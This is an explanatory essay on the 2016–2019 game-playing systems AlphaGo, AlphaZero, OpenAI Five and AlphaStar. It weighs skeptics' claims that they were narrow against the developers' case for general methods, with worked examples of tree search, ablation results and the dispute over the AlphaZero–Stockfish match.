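# The game-playing systems of 2016–2019 and the case that they were narrow

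## The four systems and the claims made about them

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that beat leading human players, or the strongest existing programs, in results published between 2016 and 2019. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, built three of them, and OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, built OpenAI Five. All four learned largely by playing enormous numbers of games. Some researchers took their wins as a sign that general methods of machine learning had arrived, while skeptics saw narrow feats that depended on conditions rarely found in problems outside games.

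Researchers had long used games to test AI by then. As Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2020), Alan Turing proposed a design for a chess program in a 1952 paper, and IBM's Deep Blue used the same basic design when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Attention then moved to Go, where programs had stalled at strong amateur level.

### The games and the results

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, too many for any program to examine.

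Chess has a smaller board than Go and fewer choices, with about 35 possible moves per turn over about 80 turns, or roughly 10^123 sequences. As in Go, both players see the whole position. AlphaZero also played shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero", and a team wins by destroying a structure in the opposing base. Much of the map stays hidden. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program had to make roughly 20,000 successive decisions in a game of about 45 minutes.

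StarCraft II is a war game, usually played one against one, in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and scouts for an enemy who is mostly out of sight. Players choose among three "races" with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a program faces about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

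| Date | System | Game | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 (announced January 2016) | AlphaGo | Go | Fan Hui, European champion | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals | Won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Go | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | Won 3–0 |
| December 2017 (published) | AlphaZero | Chess | Stockfish, a champion program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
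| December 2017 (published) | AlphaZero | Shogi | Elmo, a champion program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| December 2017 (published) | AlphaZero | Go | AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, after three days of training | Won 60–40 |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Dario "TLO" Wünsch, professional | Won 5–0 |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, professional | Won 5–0 |
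| January 2019 (reported) | AlphaStar, prototype with a restricted view | StarCraft II | MaNa | Lost an exhibition match |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | OG, world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 3,193 public teams | Won 99.4% of 7,257 games |
| October 2019 (published) | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Players on the public online ladder | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

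These results provide different kinds of evidence. A match of two or five games against a champion shows that a program can reach a very high level, but gives human opponents little time to find a weakness. That is why OpenAI opened its system to the public, and 29 teams found ways to win. The 99.4% win rate should be discounted slightly, because OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that opponents abandoned. AlphaStar played its ladder games anonymously, so nobody could study it over repeated games, and Vinyals and colleagues say that its rating does not measure how well it would withstand such study.

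### How the programs learn and choose moves

Noughts and crosses is small enough to serve as an example. Suppose crosses holds the top-left and top-middle squares, noughts holds the middle-left and centre, and it is crosses' turn. Five squares are free. Top-right wins at once. Middle-right stops noughts from completing the middle row and leads to a draw if both sides play well. Any of the three bottom squares loses if noughts replies with middle-right, which completes the row.

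Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. Here the reward could be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. The learner is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A policy network takes the position and gives a probability for each possible action. Before training, it might give each of the five squares a probability of about 0.2. After enough games, it should give nearly all the probability to the top-right square.

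One standard update rule, which Silver and colleagues used for AlphaGo, changes the parameters θ after each game in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂θ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in position s, and z is +1 if the player who moved went on to win and −1 if that player lost. After a win the rule makes every move the winner chose more probable, including the bad ones. Only over many games do the bad moves turn up more often in losses than in wins, which is one reason the method consumes so much experience.

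A value network predicts the final outcome of a game from a position, which lets a program judge the position without playing to the end. For the position above, with crosses to move, a good value network would give a number close to +1.

Both networks learn from games that the system generates through self-play. It plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. IBM researchers had already combined self-play with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program they developed in 1992. Self-play requires a simulator, software that computes the result of any action, so that the system can play many games quickly and in parallel. A simulator for noughts and crosses takes a few lines of code, while the simulator for Dota 2 was the commercial game itself, whose logic runs to hundreds of thousands of lines.

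Tree search means examining possible continuations during play. In the example, a program tries each free square in the simulator, then each reply, and finds that top-right wins. It would find this even with an untrained network. Chess and Go have far too many continuations to examine them all, so a program has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached. Deep Blue did this with a formula that people had written. Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat dates to 2006, samples continuations instead of trying every move, and returns more often to those that have gone well. AlphaGo used a policy network to choose which moves to examine and a value network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

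The papers repeatedly use Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of the time. A rating holds only relative to the players in the pool. Ratings also reveal little about skill when most games are drawn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, would always draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, note a milder form of this problem in top-level chess, where frequent draws compress the scale.

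An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. In the noughts-and-crosses program, for example, one could switch off the look-ahead, leave the network unchanged, and measure how far the results drop. Ablations of large systems can take a lot of computation. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details of OpenAI Five, some of them large, without full ablations.

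### Two senses of "search"

People who called these systems "just search" could have meant either tree search or training. Tree search happens during a game, starts again at each position and doesn't change the network. Training happens before the match and searches by trial and error for parameter settings that win games.

OpenAI Five won by search only if "search" means optimisation during training, rather than look-ahead during play. During a game, it fed each observation into its policy network and sampled an action from the output, without building a tree of possible continuations. Its training adjusted about 159 million parameters over ten months. Every trained neural network is also produced by optimisation, including those that recognise faces or translate text, so search in this sense cannot be what makes a game player narrow.

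### Five skeptical claims

The skeptical reading is easier to assess in pieces, because its parts call for different tests and fit the four systems to different degrees.

The claim that the strength came from search, in the sense of look-ahead, applies to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The natural test is to turn the look-ahead off, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo. Its policy network, choosing moves with no look-ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The network itself was therefore quite skilled. But Pachi ranked as a 2-dan amateur, far below Lee Sedol, so the result does not show that the network could have beaten a champion without look-ahead.

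*It needed vast computing power and experience.* AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. OpenAI Five's training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or some 6.7 × 10^22 operations (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, each agent gained up to 200 years of playing experience. Playing took much less computing power than training. AlphaZero played its matches on one machine with four chips, and the January version of AlphaStar ran on a single desktop graphics processor. To test the claim, one could check whether later programs reach the same level with much less computing power and experience, and whether the approach works at all where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

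*It needed a simulator and an unambiguous score.* A Go program can play as many games as its owners can pay for, and the rules settle who won each one. A household robot cannot break a million real cups while learning to carry them, and people may disagree about whether an essay is good. Some tasks have a clear score but no simulator. A test of this claim has to use a problem that lacks a simulator, a clear score, or both.

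*People shaped the setup by hand.* This fits OpenAI Five well. The program could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts set the order in which it bought items. Its designers also used reward shaping, adding hand-chosen intermediate rewards (for collecting resources, say) to the reward for the final win or loss. AlphaGo and AlphaStar both started by imitating records of human games. The claim fits AlphaZero less well, because it started from random play with only the rules, though people still decided how to represent the board and the moves. Ablations are the obvious test, where anyone has run them.

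*Nothing transferred.* Transfer is the use of what was learned on one task to do better on another. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so what the chess network learned did not help the shogi network. AlphaStar had separate networks even for the three races within one game. A test for transfer gives a trained system a changed game or a new one. Retraining from scratch with the same method does not test for transfer, so its success would not count against this claim.

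Skeptics concluded from these points that the wins were weak evidence that general intelligence was near. General intelligence here means competence across most of the intellectual work that people do. The conclusion also depends on the premise that either what the games supplied is scarce elsewhere and will stay scarce, or methods that do well with it are not a step toward anything broader. One can accept all five claims about the systems of 2016–2019 and still reject that premise. A skeptic could also drop the claim about search and keep the conclusion, since the dependence on a simulator would be enough to support it.

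### The case that the methods were general

The people who built the systems mostly did not consider them narrow. They saw the achievement as a method of learning, and said they started with games because games are hard to play well but easy to run and score. Berner and colleagues call games stepping stones to real-world problems.

Their best evidence was that successive systems relied less on human knowledge of a particular game. Traditional chess programs used features crafted by human experts and search tricks particular to chess, and adapting one to another game took a lot of human work. AlphaGo learned its evaluation, though with help from human games. AlphaZero used no human games, and DeepMind ran the same algorithm, network design and settings on chess, shogi and Go, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. Chess and shogi were also harder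 tests for this kind of network. As Silver and colleagues point out, Go suits it because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and concern neighbouring points, while in chess a queen can act across the whole board and pawns move in one direction only. Plaat describes this history as progress from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence", which seems to me about the right strength of wording.

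The video game results addressed a different doubt, that success depended on orderly board games in which everything is visible. Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide information, run in real time and separate a decision from its consequences by thousands of steps. OpenAI succeeded at Dota 2 mainly by scaling up existing reinforcement learning techniques. On this reading, the very high cost of training is encouraging. If a known method improves with more computation, then money and engineering are part of what it needs to solve harder problems, and computation tends to get cheaper.

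On this view, the charge that nothing transferred should be judged by whether the method works in other domains, not by whether a network trained on Go can play shogi. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's components as general-purpose and name personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as fields that share StarCraft's difficulties. DeepMind's January post adds weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding, on the grounds that they too involve predictions over very long sequences. In October, DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post published with the paper, that it expected the methods "could be applied to many other domains".

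These were forecasts by the developers, based on similarities between the games and real-world tasks. A self-driving car, like a StarCraft player, acts in real time on partial information, but no one can reset a street and replay the last ten seconds a million times. The list of shared difficulties leaves out the simulator and the score, which the skeptics had pointed to. Berner and colleagues could cite other work in which reinforcement learning had handled robotic manipulation and text summarization, so the method was already not confined to games. But none of the four papers reports a trial of its own system on anything other than a game.

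## AlphaGo and its learned tree search, 2015–2016

The 2016 AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues contains enough experiments to estimate how far the skeptics' claims about search, computing power, simulators and hand-made design apply to the program. AlphaGo has four main trained parts. One policy network imitates human players. Another starts as a copy of the first and improves through self-play. A value network predicts the winner, and a small, fast policy plays games out to the end. Tree search combines these parts during a match.

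### Imitation first, then self-play

DeepMind began with records of 160,000 games played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, a Go website. The games contained 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the human chose. The network had 13 layers and took in the board as a 19 × 19 image. Training raised the probability it gave to the human's move. DeepMind set aside a million positions as a test, and the best network picked the human's move in 57.0% of them, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

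AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller, faster network than the one that scored 57.0%. The match network used one orientation of the board, took about 5 milliseconds per position and scored 55.4%. The more accurate network averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections, which took about 55 milliseconds. When DeepMind played the two against each other without look-ahead, the more accurate network won 69% of the games. When each guided AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, because its small advantage in accuracy did not make up for its slowness.

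DeepMind then made a copy of the imitation network and trained it by reinforcement learning, using the update rule described earlier. In each batch of games, the copy played a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, so that it did not adapt to a single opponent. After about 1.3 million games, it beat the original network more than 80% of the time. This stage took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), while the imitation stage had taken about three weeks on the same number.

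The self-play network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, which gives a search more to examine, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. The program that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, therefore used a network trained only on human games to suggest moves, and self-play influenced its choices through the value network.

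### Why human games were not enough

DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, but the network overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training examples instead of learning a pattern that held for other games. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual result, was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a game of 200 moves supplies 200 positions and only one outcome. The value network could therefore do well in training by memorising who won each game, without learning to evaluate positions.

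To fix this, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and kept one position from each. The procedure for each game was as follows:

1. Pick a move number at random, and let the imitation network play both sides up to that point.
2. Play one random legal move, to make the positions more varied.
3. Store the resulting position, and let the self-play network play both sides to the end.
4. Record who won.

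After training on these positions, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the overfitting had almost disappeared.

Keeping one position from each KGS game would have left only 160,000 examples. With a simulator, DeepMind could generate 30 million new games, almost 190 times as many as the collection contained. A hospital that wanted to predict the outcome of an operation from its records would have a similar problem, since all the measurements from one patient share one outcome, but it could not perform millions more operations to get more examples.

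A single evaluation by the resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out 100 times with the self-play network and averaging the results, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search uses the networks

The search builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores three numbers:

- P(s, a), the prior probability, is how likely the imitation network considers the move.
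- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through it.

Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every step it selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

The second term is a bonus scaled by c. It is larger for moves that a strong human would be likely to play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice eventually depends on Q.

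When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there, called a leaf, in two ways. The value network gives a prediction v between −1 and +1. The fast policy also plays the game out to the end, which is called a rollout, and this gives a result z of +1 or −1. The fast policy picks the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but needs 2 microseconds to choose a move. AlphaGo then combines the two results:

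V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

DeepMind set the mixing parameter λ to 0.5, which gives the value network's estimate and the rollout result equal weight in V, the evaluation of the leaf position. The search then averages V into the action value Q of every move along the path to that position and adds one to each move's visit count N.

This example uses three of the possible moves from a position where the search has already run ten simulations. The values are from the point of view of the player to move, and c is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

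| Move | Q | N | P | Bonus, P / (1 + N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.12 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Move A has the better average so far, but the search has tried B only once, so B has the larger bonus and the next simulation goes to B. Suppose the value network gives the new leaf a value of 0.40 and the rollout ends in a loss. Then V = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.30. The average for B drops to (0.12 − 0.30) / 2 = −0.09, its bonus drops to 0.30 / 3 = 0.10, and its total is now 0.01, so the search goes back to A. If the rollout had ended in a win, V would have been 0.70 and the total for B would have risen to 0.51. One rollout can change the estimate this much only because B has so few visits, and the noise averages out over thousands of simulations.

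The search almost never tries move C because the imitation network gives it such a low probability. Most of the 250 or so legal moves are similarly unlikely, so the policy network makes Go manageable by steering the search away from them. But the search may then overlook a good move that people rarely play. The full formula reduces this risk by setting c to 5 times the square root of the total number of visits to the position. An untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 therefore has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, so more computation makes the search more likely to try it.

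When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is less sensitive to outliers than playing the move with the highest Q.

None of these steps is specific to Go. Silver and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search had already led to advances in scheduling, planning and other fields. But the search requires the exact position that follows from each move, and it must play thousands of games to the end while the clock runs. AlphaGo therefore depended on a simulator during its matches as well as in training.

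### How much of the strength was search

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with different components removed. All the versions ran on a single machine with up to five seconds per move.

| Components in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts (full AlphaGo) | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
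| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Where DeepMind removed the policy network, a simpler policy built on small hand-designed patterns supplied the prior probabilities.

AlphaGo's search and policy network were each weak on their own, with ratings of 1,457 and 1,517. Together with the value network, they reached 2,890. Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, relied on a highly tuned Monte Carlo tree search and was rated 1,929. "Just search" therefore describes the programs AlphaGo overtook better than it describes AlphaGo.

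AlphaGo still needed search. The policy network playing without it was rated 1,373 Elo points below the full program, a gap that corresponds to winning about one game in 2,700. That win rate is an extrapolation. The policy network lost every game it played against full AlphaGo, but they played so few that the 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's win rate runs from 81% to 100%.

Without look-ahead, the self-play network won 85% of its games against Pachi, while the best earlier network, trained only to imitate people, had won 11%. Training had therefore given the network much of what Pachi had to work out afresh at each move. But Pachi was far from the strongest program. AlphaGo's own imitation network, also without look-ahead, won 55% of its games against a version of Pachi running 400,000 simulations, but only 8% against Crazy Stone.

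AlphaGo could beat other Go programs with far less hardware than its distributed version used. Running on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. The distributed version, which ran on many machines with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

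DeepMind also measured how AlphaGo's rating changed with the number of processors, at two seconds per move. Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, but going from four to eight added only 40. The distributed version, with 22 times as many GPUs as the eight-GPU version, rated 250 points higher, and a larger version with 280 GPUs added another 28. AlphaGo needed some parallel hardware to run its slow networks, but beyond a few GPUs, each additional one added much less.

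The cluster may have mattered more against people. The single machine's rating of 2,890 was close to Fan Hui's 2,908, and DeepMind played him with the distributed version, rated 3,140. However, only ten games link the human and computer ratings, so a difference of a few dozen points between a person and a program means little.

IBM's Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million chess positions a second, according to slides from the Hot Chips conference on processor design. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and they call this selective approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". AlphaGo did choose much more carefully what to examine, but the comparison does not show that it used less computation, because evaluating a position with its neural networks takes several orders of magnitude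 more arithmetic than using a traditional chess formula.

### What people supplied by hand

Deep Blue's designers set out to put every evaluation rule from the chess books onto a chip. AlphaGo had no such list of rules for judging a position and no library of opening moves. But its networks received more than the positions of the stones. The policy network's input was 48 grids of numbers, each 19 × 19, that DeepMind had designed.

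Some grids marked the colour of each stone and how recently a player had placed it. Others counted the empty points next to each group, which determine whether the opponent can capture it, and the stones that a move would capture or lose. One ruled out moves that fill in a player's own safe territory. Two more gave AlphaGo the result of a small built-in search for "ladders", a well-known tactical problem in which a sequence of forced moves can run across the whole board and end in a capture.

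To measure how much these features helped the policy network, Silver and colleagues trained a version on 12 of the 48 grids, which held only the stones and the recent moves. It predicted human moves with 54.7% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the standard network. With this version guiding its search, AlphaGo won 34% of games against AlphaGo with the standard network, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The hand-made features helped, but they account for a small part of AlphaGo's lead of almost 1,000 points over Crazy Stone. The test covered only the policy network, so the features could have mattered more to the value network. The fast rollout policy also relied on hand-designed patterns and a few common-sense rules of Go.

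People contributed more through the human games, which were used to train the policy network that guided the search and the fast policy that played the rollouts. The games also gave the self-play network its starting point. The 2016 paper includes no version that learned without them, so its ablations do not measure how much AlphaGo depended on human play.

### The matches

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015. He also played five informal games under faster time limits and won two. AlphaGo's overall record of 8–2 is a better guide to the gap between them than the official 5–0, which counted only the formal games.

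DeepMind had made AlphaGo much stronger by the time it played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rates the version that played Lee at 3,739, against 3,144 for the version that had beaten Fan Hui. The later version used a similar approach, but DeepMind had trained it over several months, and it ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks. The evidence from the 2016 ablations therefore applies only approximately to the Lee match.

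AlphaGo won the first three games. In the second, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professional commentators. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculates probabilities, but changed his mind when he saw one of its moves: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Move 37 is evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate its human examples. A network trained to predict human moves would give such a move a very low prior probability, like move C in the example above. AlphaGo could play it only because the search tried it anyway and kept finding good results, which required look-ahead and an evaluation that did not simply copy human habits.

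Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, whose probability Google also put at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate collapsed only at move 87, after which AlphaGo made a series of poor moves and eventually resigned. A plausible explanation is AlphaGo's dependence on human-like suggestions, since the search spends little effort on replies rated very unlikely, but this is conjecture. One loss is also too little evidence to tell how often such blind spots occurred or whether Lee could have found another. AlphaGo won the fifth game, making the final score 4–1.

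Google wrote that the match "bodes well for AI's potential in solving other problems" because the learning methods were general-purpose. But it said in the same post that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off, and the skeptics agreed.

AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. It had already won 60 online games against leading professionals without a loss. It won the first of its three games against Ke by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of the margin, so the close score does not mean that Ke nearly won.

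Master had a different design from the 2016 program. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, it used the learning algorithm and network of AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, but kept human data and hand-made features. It was rated 4,858 and ran on one machine with four TPUs. AlphaGo became much stronger over 2015 and 2016 while the hardware it needed during a game shrank. A chart from Google DeepMind (2017) shows the rated power of the processors falling from over 40,000 watts for the version that played Fan Hui to about 10,000 for the one that played Lee, and to a small fraction of that for Master.

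## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, 2017–2019

The 2016 ablations did not settle how much AlphaGo depended on human play. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing a human game. Two months later AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi, and in November 2019 MuZero looked ahead without using the game's rules. Each program did without something people had supplied to its predecessor, so the series shows which kinds of human help the method could drop and which it still used.

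### How search trained the network

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network where AlphaGo had several. The network's input is 17 grids, which hold the stones in the last eight positions and the colour of the player to move. It outputs a list p with a probability for every move and a single number v that predicts the winner. The search works much as it did in AlphaGo but without rollouts, so v alone evaluates each new leaf.

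The bigger change was in training. AlphaGo's self-play update rule made every move of a won game more likely, good or bad. AlphaGo Zero got separate feedback on each move because it ran a tree search during its training games as well as in matches. The search ran 1,600 simulations from each position, which took about 0.4 seconds, and each move's share of the visits gave a second list of probabilities, π, alongside the network's own. Since the search usually selected stronger moves than the network alone, π could serve as the network's training target.

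Silver and colleagues combine this target with the result of the game, z, in one loss, a number that training tries to make small:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third discourages large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting.

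Suppose a position has two sensible moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30, and it predicts v = 0.2. The search runs 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B, so π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The player to move goes on to win, so z = 1. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 0.99, and it would drop to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched π. Training therefore raises v and shifts probability from A to B. It would shift probability to B even if the player had lost, because z appears only in the first term.

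One training cycle runs as follows:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a full search for every move. The program adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that it may try any legal move, and for the first 30 moves it picks moves in proportion to their visits.
2. For every position, it stores the position itself, π and the eventual winner.
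3. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to reduce the loss.
4. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over step 1.

At the start, the network's outputs are uninformative, and so are most of the search results based on them. The only useful information comes from the rules, which determine who won each random game. From these results, the value output can learn that some positions win more often than others. The search then favours moves that lead to such positions, and the policy output learns to suggest those moves.

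### What AlphaGo Zero showed about human games and search

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs while the older system used 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and produced 29 million games. This version reached a rating of 5,185 and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human data.

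DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. This network was better at predicting human moves and the winners of human games, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Human games were therefore useful but not necessary for learning Go, since they gave a faster start but seem to have held the program back later.

The self-taught program found many standard human corner sequences on its own and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early. AlphaGo had received the outcome of ladders as an input, so this built-in knowledge had saved training time but was not necessary.

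Without tree search, the network from the 40-day run picked each move in a single step and had a rating of 3,055. That is less than 100 points below the 2015 system that beat Fan Hui using search and 176 GPUs. Adding search raised the rating by 2,130 points, compared with 1,373 in the 2016 ablation. The better network made search more valuable, and a skeptic would have been right to say that AlphaGo Zero could not reach its level without search.

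Some of the gain came from network design rather than self-play. DeepMind trained networks of four designs on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo's older design with a residual network, a type then leading in image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the new algorithm above all for the program's power, but these two human design choices account for a large part of the improvement over AlphaGo.

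The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that people still built into the program. The program had the rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. The structure of its network matched the board's grid, and its training used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. The list does not include tree search, an omission that matters to the psychologist Gary Marcus's argument about built-in knowledge.

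### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero dropped some features that AlphaGo Zero had kept. It no longer rotated or reflected positions, because doing so changes their meaning in chess and shogi. Its network predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. DeepMind also removed the 55% test and continuously updated a single network, which played all the training games.

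Self-play for each game ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, with 800 simulations per move. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and finished training after nine hours and 44 million games. The four-hour figure, which made headlines, was so short because Google could spare so many chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do those four hours of self-play.

| Game | Opponent | First result (2017), 100 games | Revised result (2018) |
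|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 60 | Won 61% |

During the first chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero examined 40,000 and Elmo 35 million. As with Deep Blue, the gap shows how selective the search was but doesn't measure how much arithmetic the search took.

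Stockfish and AlphaZero also used their evaluations differently. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose the move the evaluation formula rates best for it, and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. If the formula badly overrates a single position, that error can decide the move. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the evaluations of all the positions examined below a move, so errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest this is one reason the method suits neural networks, which are powerful but sometimes badly wrong.

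Later chess programs cast doubt on how deep this difference goes. Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search and added a neural network to the evaluation, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a computer chess rating list of 19 April 2026 with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, at 3444. The leading chess engine therefore combines learned evaluation with a search that specialists spent decades tuning for the game. AlphaZero's general method overtook the specialised programs of its day, but specialisation remained useful.

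### The argument over the first Stockfish match

DeepMind had given each program exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that this disabled a feature his team had put much effort into, the program's ability to recognise a critical moment and spend more time on it. He also pointed out that the version of Stockfish was a year old and that its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small at 1 gigabyte for 64 processing threads. Some chess experts added that Stockfish should have had its usual library of openings. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the unequal hardware.

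The final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), reports a new match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which let Stockfish manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same number as in the championship it had won, with a 32-gigabyte hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, as well as matches that started from common human openings or from the positions used in the computer championship.

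These results answer Romstad's objections to the settings, though the objections had some merit. Counting a draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.5% in the second, a lead of about 50. DeepMind changed several things between the matches, so the drop can't be attributed to the time control or the hash table alone.

Nakamura's complaint is harder to settle. AlphaZero was designed for GPUs or TPUs, which Stockfish could not use, so no machine was equally fair to both. AlphaZero's four TPUs were roughly comparable to four Titan V graphics cards, well short of a supercomputer. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of the thinking time, which suggests that its advantage didn't depend on a small difference in processing power. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not repeat the match. Leela Chess Zero, which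 volunteers trained from scratch, provides better independent evidence because it later competed with Stockfish at roughly equal strength for several championships.

### What "general" meant

AlphaZero was general in its learning procedure, which was the same for all three games except for the exploration noise and, according to the 2018 paper, the schedule that controls how fast the network changes during training. Each trained network could play only one game. The chess network could not make a legal move in shogi, because shogi's board and moves do not fit the network's inputs and outputs.

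People also translated each game into a form the network could use. For chess, the input is 119 grids, which show the pieces in the last eight positions and record facts that the placement of the pieces doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle or how often a position has occurred. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. Each of the 64 starting squares has 56 entries for moves in a straight line (eight directions and up to seven squares), 8 for knight moves and 9 for pawns that promote to something other than a queen. The program uses the rules to set the probability of illegal moves to zero.

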